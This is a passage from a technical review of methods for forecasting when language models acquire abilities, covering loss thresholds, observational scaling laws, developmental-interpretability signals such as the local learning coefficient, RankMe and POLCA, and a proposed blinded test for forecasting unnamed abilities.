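Snell and colleagues used the loss as their measure of scale because models of different sizes tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* contains the most direct evidence for this. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and gave their checkpoints 12 tests in English and Chinese. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of math problems), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The checkpoints of all three sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss.

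Once one model has crossed such a threshold, a forecaster can predict when the next model will cross it, because that model's loss is predictable. The first crossing still comes as a surprise, and the researchers make this part of their definition of an emergent ability. Models with a higher loss lack the ability and models with a lower loss have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the higher losses.

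The researchers held training data, tokenization and architecture fixed, so the value of 2.2 also applies only to models that share them. Snell and colleagues compared two generations of OpenLLaMA that differ only in their training data, measuring the loss of both on the same outside text. The second generation acquired the abilities needed for MMLU and the common-sense test at a higher loss than the first. A threshold measured on one training set can therefore predict a transition too late for a model trained on better data.

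In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predict a model's performance on a test from its scores on other tests, rather than from its loss. This lets them combine models from different developers without training any themselves. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The scores are strongly correlated, so three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation. The first, which is roughly the model's average score, captures nearly 80% by itself. The other two reflect its strengths in reasoning and programming.

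Within a family, the first number rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but Ruan and colleagues assume that the relationship between the three numbers and a harder task is the same for all of them:

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

Here *q* is the error rate on the harder task, rescaled between 0 and 1, and *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the three numbers. This makes the score an S-shaped curve. With dozens of models instead of the three to five in a typical family, several apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth. Ruan and colleagues report that they could predict these from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also published their fitted curves in advance so that they could be tested on later models.

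The method works when some of the weaker models have begun to improve on the harder task. If they all score exactly at chance, many S-shaped curves fit equally well, so the data don't determine where the rise begins. Using more models reduces this problem because some are likely to be near the start of the rise. For an ability that no existing model has, using several model families is no better than using one.

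### Why the curves often fail

The methods based on loss assume that a lower loss brings a better score, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong answers. This is the objection in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and three models of increasing size assign these probabilities:

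| | Canberra | Sydney | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2% | 1% | right |
| Medium model | 10% | 15% | wrong |
| Large model | 60% | 10% | right |

The probability of the correct answer, Canberra, rises steadily, so the loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 2.3 to 0.5 nats. But the score goes from right to wrong and back to right. Predicting the score requires forecasting the probabilities of both Canberra and Sydney, and the overall loss contains little information about the probability of Sydney.

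A forecaster could fit a separate curve to each listed answer, or use tests with written answers, which don't depend on a few listed alternatives. Averaging over many questions also helps when different models choose different wrong answers. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, the loss and the score had a rank correlation of −0.996 in the models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the two can remain closely related after averaging. The relationship is weakest when a class of questions has the same kind of plausible wrong answer.

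In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found that the score followed a simple function of the loss closely enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another. When they measured the loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. Changes in the experimental setup can matter as much. In one project, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell with scale, while in another they followed a clean curve, even though the projects shared some training data.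 One difference between the projects was the number of answer options.

The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable. They also trace one apparent failure, on a test of yes-or-no questions, to models whose losses were too similar to reveal the trend. Still, a forecaster has to show that a curve fits a given task in a given setup before extrapolating it, and can't do this for an ability that hasn't appeared yet because there is no curve to check.

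More recent summaries differ on whether models with the same loss have the same capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the results on forecasting task scores as mixed, but supports the idea that models with the same perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) have the same capabilities, even if those can't be predicted. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical losses differed substantially in their task performance. These views can both be true, because models with the same loss perform most alike when they are trained on the same data in the same way, and less alike when the data or training method changes.

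### From a model size to a training step

Most of these forecasts are about finished models. OpenAI predicted what GPT-4 would be able to do at the end of training, not the step at which it would learn to do it. A law based on compute alone can't easily predict that step. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion. But the larger model has seen a tenth as much text, so the two may not have the same abilities. One of the laws that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted has separate terms for parameters and tokens, so it gives a pass rate for every point in a run, but they tested it only on the end of the largest run.

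A loss threshold converts to a time more directly, because the forecaster only has to predict when the loss will reach it. This works best when the loss is falling fast. As an invented example, let the loss after *D* billion tokens be

*L* = *F* + 0.5 × (*D*/100)^(−0.3)

where *F* is the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach. The number of tokens needed to reach a threshold is then:

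| Threshold | Larger model (*F* = 1.8) | Smaller model (*F* = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 100 billion | 550 billion |
| 2.2 | 210 billion | 2,120 billion |
| 2.1 | 550 billion | 21,400 billion |

If the forecast threshold is 2.2 nats and the true threshold is 2.1, the ability appears 2.6 times as late as predicted in the larger model and ten times as late in the smaller one, so in practice it never appears there. This 0.1-nat error would count as a success by Snell and colleagues' criterion.

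The learning-rate schedule causes another error. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and the loss reaches its best value for a given number of tokens only if the schedule ends there. A scaling law fitted to finished runs therefore predicts a lower loss than a longer run will have after the same number of tokens, so it predicts the transition too early. Fitting the law to intermediate checkpoints from runs with the same schedule would reduce this error.

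Even a perfect loss forecast can't account for differences between seeds, which Baherwani and colleagues found to be large for single abilities in the Pythia models. A loss threshold may therefore predict reasonably well when the average score on thousands of exam questions will rise, but still be far off for a single ability in a single run.

The step at which induction heads form hardly depends on model size, so a developer can estimate it for a large model by training a small one with the same settings. For most other abilities, small models seem more useful for predicting the order in which abilities appear than the step at which each appears, as in the comparison of language models by Liu and colleagues.

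A newer approach skips the conversion and extends the curves of the run itself. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that most earlier methods need either a family of models of different sizes or useful scores from many models, and that a developer watching one run of a new architecture has neither. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on public checkpoints to forecast how a model's accuracy will change. Its inputs are the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens, which contain details that are lost in the average. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

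However, the average error over 66 tasks is a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts transitions. If a forecaster predicted 65 tasks perfectly and missed a 50-point jump on the last one, its average error would be only 0.76 points. Testing such a network as a warning system would require scoring it only on tasks where accuracy is still at chance when the network makes its forecast, including some where accuracy never rises.

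## Capabilities that no one has named in advance

All the forecasts so far concern abilities that someone had already named. Researchers need a test for an ability to measure a forecast's lead time, and most methods also require that test, or examples of the task, to make the forecast. OpenAI had to score small models on programming problems, and Snell and colleagues had to finetune models on thousands of solved examples. Howe's alarm for induction also required knowing which attention head forms first. Xu's commutator defect requires no knowledge of the task, but it doesn't indicate which ability is coming, and Xu still needed a known test to measure its lead times.

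A laboratory may also want a warning of an ability it hasn't thought to test for, even if the warning is incomplete. The easiest goal is to predict that something is about to change. It is more useful to predict which data the change will affect, for example that the loss is about to fall on text with nested brackets. The hardest goal is to predict what the model will be able to do, precisely enough to write a test for it.

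Predicting only that a transition is coming may be of little use. Suppose a model goes through 500 small transitions at random times over 200,000 steps. An alarm that predicts a transition within the next 1,000 steps would then be right 92% of the time, no matter when it went off. To be informative, the alarm would also have to predict the transition's size.

### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided training into stages without choosing abilities first. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given point. Take all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks approximately as

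*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, and *c* and *m* are other constants. Three networks with two weights, *x* and *y*, show what λ measures (*m* is 1 in all of them):

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Factor by which the volume shrinks when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² + *y*² | 1 | 100 |
| *x*² + *y*⁴ | ¾ | 32 |
| *x*² (*y* has no effect) | ½ | 10 |

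Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Instead, Hoogland and colleagues start at a checkpoint and take a random walk through nearby weights, favoring low loss and pulling the walk back toward the start. The estimate is

λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss on the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where *n* is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the walk favors low loss. If many directions are flat, the walk easily finds weights with a low loss, and the estimate is small.

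They tracked this estimate in a two-layer language model with about three million weights and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve leveled off, which gave five stages. Then they looked for what had changed in the model during each stage. The model first learned which tokens follow each other and then learned common longer phrases. After that it formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

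That is good evidence that the stages are meaningful, but it isn't a forecast, because identifying a plateau in the curve requires data from after the plateau. Even an analyst who spotted the plateau before the induction heads formed would have known only that one stage was ending. The researchers recognized the next stage because they already had a test for induction heads.

The theory behind the coefficient does offer a way to calculate when a change will come. Bayesian inference rates every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. It prefers the region of settings with the lowest score, which is approximately *n*ℓ + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a new region has a loss 0.01 lower than the current one and a λ 10 higher. The new region becomes preferred once 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about 9,100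 examples. But this calculation requires the loss and λ of a region the network hasn't reached. It also gives a number of examples, not a training step, and Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian inference and ordinary training as an analogy.

### Susceptibilities

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, looked at the same small language model in more detail, using susceptibilities. These measure how each attention head affects the prediction of each token. The calculation again uses random changes to the weights near a checkpoint:

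susceptibility = −Cov(rise in overall loss when only this head changes, loss on this token − overall loss)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that impair the head also make the token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers. Wang and colleagues plotted the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar numbers close together.

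The average susceptibility for tokens that complete a repeated pattern began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then rose quickly shortly before step 10,000. The slow rise began thousands of steps before the usual scores for induction heads changed, which happened mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500. However, the researchers had already labeled these tokens as induction patterns. A direct measure of how strongly the induction heads read from previous-token heads also began to rise around step 2,000, so susceptibilities did not reveal the change any earlier than measuring the known mechanism did. On the map, which doesn't use the labels, these tokens were still not separate at step 9,000 but were clearly separate at step 17,500.

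The map also showed a group of space tokens that nobody had been looking for, which had moved away from the rest by step 9,000. These were spaces that follow other spaces, and by the end of training they were arranged by how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had developed a way to count spaces, though they don't know how it works.

This is probably the closest anyone has come with these tools to discovering an unnamed ability during training, but Wang and colleagues found it by studying a finished run, and they report no separate test of counting to show when the ability began. They noticed it partly because "spacing" was one of the eight token categories they used to color the map. A group that cut across all eight would have been harder to see. They also warn that their tokenizer, which produces many separate space tokens, may have made the structure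 unusually prominent. The results come from one small architecture, although four seeds gave similar maps.

### Collapse and recovery of representation rank

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, a single-author preprint, reports a signal that comes before abilities appear. It uses RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a model's internal activations effectively occupy:

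1. Run the model on 200 examples of a task and collect the activations of its last layer in a matrix.
2. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the activations vary along each independent direction.
3. Divide each singular value by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and call the results *p*ᵢ.
4. Compute RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Ten equal singular values give a RankMe of 10. Two values with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

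Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks at once. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models took thousands of steps to learn addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. In all 54 combinations of these three tasks, six sizes and three seeds, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned the task. Billa also estimated the local learning coefficient in the smallest model and found no distinct event before the model learned the tasks.

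The 54-out-of-54 result is weaker than it sounds because the collapse happened at almost the same time for every task, including the easy ones. At the middle difficulty level, the earliest onset that Billa lists for a hard task is step 2,600, so a warning issued at step 1,000 in every run would also have preceded all 18 onsets listed at that level. Billa also searched for the lowest point only within the first 10,000 steps, so it was certain to precede anything the model learned after that, such as multiplying two two-digit numbers at step 43,000 or beyond.

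The collapse also occurs when no ability follows. Billa tested a logical deduction task, in which the model must put items in order, on two Pythia models:

| | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe | 6.8, at step 32 | 7.8, at step 32 |
| Recovery | by step 1,000 | by step 1,000 |
| Accuracy | peaked at 28%, then fell to 4% | 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

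An alarm based on collapse and recovery would have gone off at about the same step in both models, but it would have been false in the smaller one. Billa concludes that RankMe indicates whether a model will gain an ability, but not when it will do so relative to other tasks. These two models contradict the first part of that conclusion. The depth of the collapse also didn't predict which of the hard tasks the model would learn first.

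RankMe also requires 200 examples of the task, so someone must already have chosen the task. This is also true of another of Billa's measurements, in which a simple classifier predicts the correct next token from the model's activations before the model can do the task. For adding two-digit numbers in the smallest model, the classifier was right on 75% of tokens when the model got 43% of whole answers right. Much of that gap may arise because the classifier is scored on single tokens and the model on whole answers. If each digit is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, a three-digit sum is right 42% of the time. The gap for copying five digits is harder to explain this way, since the classifier reached 81% while the model got no answers right.

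### Grouping examples by how the model learns them

Researchers can find out which data a change will affect by looking for examples on which the model learns in the same way. Michaud and colleagues did this to estimate skill frequencies, grouping tokens with similar gradients. Two tokens that depend on the same part of the network should require similar changes to its weights.

They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, dividing 10,000 tokens into 400 groups. Most groups contained predictions of the same token, usually for a shared reason, such as a line break at a certain place in the text. Some were more abstract. One contained predictions of the next number in a numbered sequence, so the correct tokens differed.

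This method finds skills without anyone naming them first, but only skills the model already has, because Michaud and colleagues selected tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly. A forecaster would have to group tokens that the model still gets wrong. Before the relevant part of the network has formed, the gradients for those tokens may have little in common except which token they make more likely. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Michaud and colleagues call it neither principled nor scalable.

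Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use the movement of the weights as well. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each example's loss among different directions in weight space. If the weights move by a small amount from one checkpoint to the next, the part of the change that belongs to direction *b* is approximately

(gradient along *b*) × (movement along *b*)

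plus a correction for curvature. With a gradient of −2 and a movement of 0.01, the loss changes by −0.02. Adding these changes up over training gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction. Examples whose curves drop at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but didn't isolate carrying, where a 1 moves over from the previous digit. Carries made up 51% of the examples in the best group, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. This comparison favors POLCA, because it forms separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure one. In a model trained on Wikipedia, one group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The group's loss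 along one direction dropped abruptly while the total loss stayed smooth.

The paper also reports that 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough after the ordinary loss had leveled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. This figure is less convincing than the carrying result because the paper dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply and sets no minimum size. Every curve has such a point, so a curve containing only noise could be counted as having a late breakthrough.

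POLCA can't give a warning in its present form because it finds its directions using checkpoints from throughout the run. It also keeps only the directions along which the average loss is lower at the end than at the start. A forecaster would have only past checkpoints, and the direction that matters for the next skill may not stand out in them yet.

### A probe without labels that failed

In the grokking benchmark, Howe tested a spectral probe, which summarizes the pattern of variation inside the network without using labels. In the first validation, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, more than three times as many as the best combined rule gave on familiar runs.

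Howe then registered a confirmation test and applied the probe to fresh runs. The probe raised false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure and would never generalize. Howe examined single runs and found that the probe was mostly detecting the experimental intervention rather than the approach of generalization.

A signal that merely detects an intervention can appear to predict the transition. If most runs with the intervention eventually generalize, the signal will be right about most of them. It will also go off very early, because the intervention starts long before the transition. Testing on more runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, which only shows up in runs that have the intervention but never develop the ability.

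Other signals could have the same problem. Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signs for four kinds of transition but reported no lead times or false-alarm rates.

### Can anyone anticipate an unnamed ability?

Kendiukhov (2025) argues in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that studying how abilities form could let developers notice the precursors of unsafe behavior and intervene during training. The review cites evidence that simple circuits form before complex ones and that training loss predicts abilities better than model size does.

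If many abilities depend on the same precursor, a laboratory could watch for that precursor without listing the abilities. But the more abilities share it, the less it indicates which one will appear, as the false alarms in Howe's trap language showed. A common loss level doesn't help predict unnamed abilities, because someone must first have seen the ability in another model.

A more promising approach is to list the skills a model already has and write tests for their combinations. For example, the 53 simple tasks that Liu and colleagues used in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* can form 2,756 ordered pairs, which a program could test at every checkpoint. Writing these tests doesn't predict when a combination will appear, and some combinations appear before their components. But it identifies many abilities in advance, so the ordinary prediction methods can then be applied to them.

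Researchers could also use the tools that work after the fact to discover a skill in a small finished model, write a test for it, and forecast it in a larger model. I think this is their most realistic use. The maps from Wang and colleagues' four seeds were similar, which suggests that such discoveries can carry over between runs. The tools would not help with an ability that only the largest model acquires, which is the case developers worry about most.

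One reason to think that forecasts of unnamed abilities can't work is that there are too many possible signals. If a laboratory monitors 1,000 independent signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, it will get an average of ten false alarms per run. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run at 5%, it would have to reduce each signal's rate to about 0.005%, and verifying that rate for even one signal would take around 60,000 blocked runs. The laboratory can avoid this by treating all the signals as one alarm and setting a threshold for the whole collection. Then 59 blocked runs without an alarm are enough to verify the 5% rate, but the higher thresholds will probably shorten the warning.

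Blocked runs are harder to create here, because nobody can remove whatever rewards an ability they haven't identified. If the aim is only to predict which data will be affected, the unaffected data can partly replace blocked runs. Suppose the loss is about to fall sharply on 2% of the examples that a model still gets wrong. If a forecaster picks 1,000 of these examples and the loss falls sharply on 200 of them, the forecast is right ten times as often as random picks would be. The other 800 are false positives, which the forecaster can count within the same run. Examples from the same run aren't independent, though, so having many of them doesn't replace having many runs.

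A developer with only one large run for each training recipe would have to calibrate on small models. This is risky because, in Billa's results, RankMe followed almost the same path in both Pythia models, but only the larger one learned logical deduction.

### A fair test

Howe's tests of frozen rules on new configurations are a good starting point, but Howe knew that the ability was induction. A test for unnamed abilities has to hide this from the forecaster. It could work as follows:

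1. One team trains many small models. In each run, the data reward either one skill drawn at random from a large secret list or none of them. The team writes a test for each skill and seals it.
2. The team varies the learning rate, the weight decay and any other interventions independently of the skill, so that detecting a changed setting doesn't help. In some runs without the skill, its likely precursors are useful for another purpose.
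3. A separate team of forecasters receives the checkpoints one at a time. It must submit each forecast before seeing the next checkpoint.
4. A forecast contains a range of dates, a set of examples on which the loss will fall, and a description of the new ability.
5. After the last forecast, the first team opens the tests and scores the three parts separately.

Judges may disagree about whether a description matches a skill. To avoid this, the forecasters could pick the skill from a list of 20 candidates after submitting everything else. A random guess would be right 5% of the time, so getting four correct answers in ten runs by luck would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

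Forecasters should also have to outperform very simple rules. A rule that always predicts the transition at the same point in training would have exposed the weakness of the RankMe result. For predicting which examples will be affected, the obvious rule is to choose those whose loss has already started to fall.

Even this test uses skills that somebody invented, which may be easier to recognize than skills that arise from ordinary text. A follow-up could use a normal language model training run. The forecasters would seal their lists of examples during training, and another team would later search the complete run for hidden transitions with a tool such as POLCA. The forecasters would have to use a different method from that team, because a shared method could produce the same errors in both sets of results and appear to confirm transitions that never happened.
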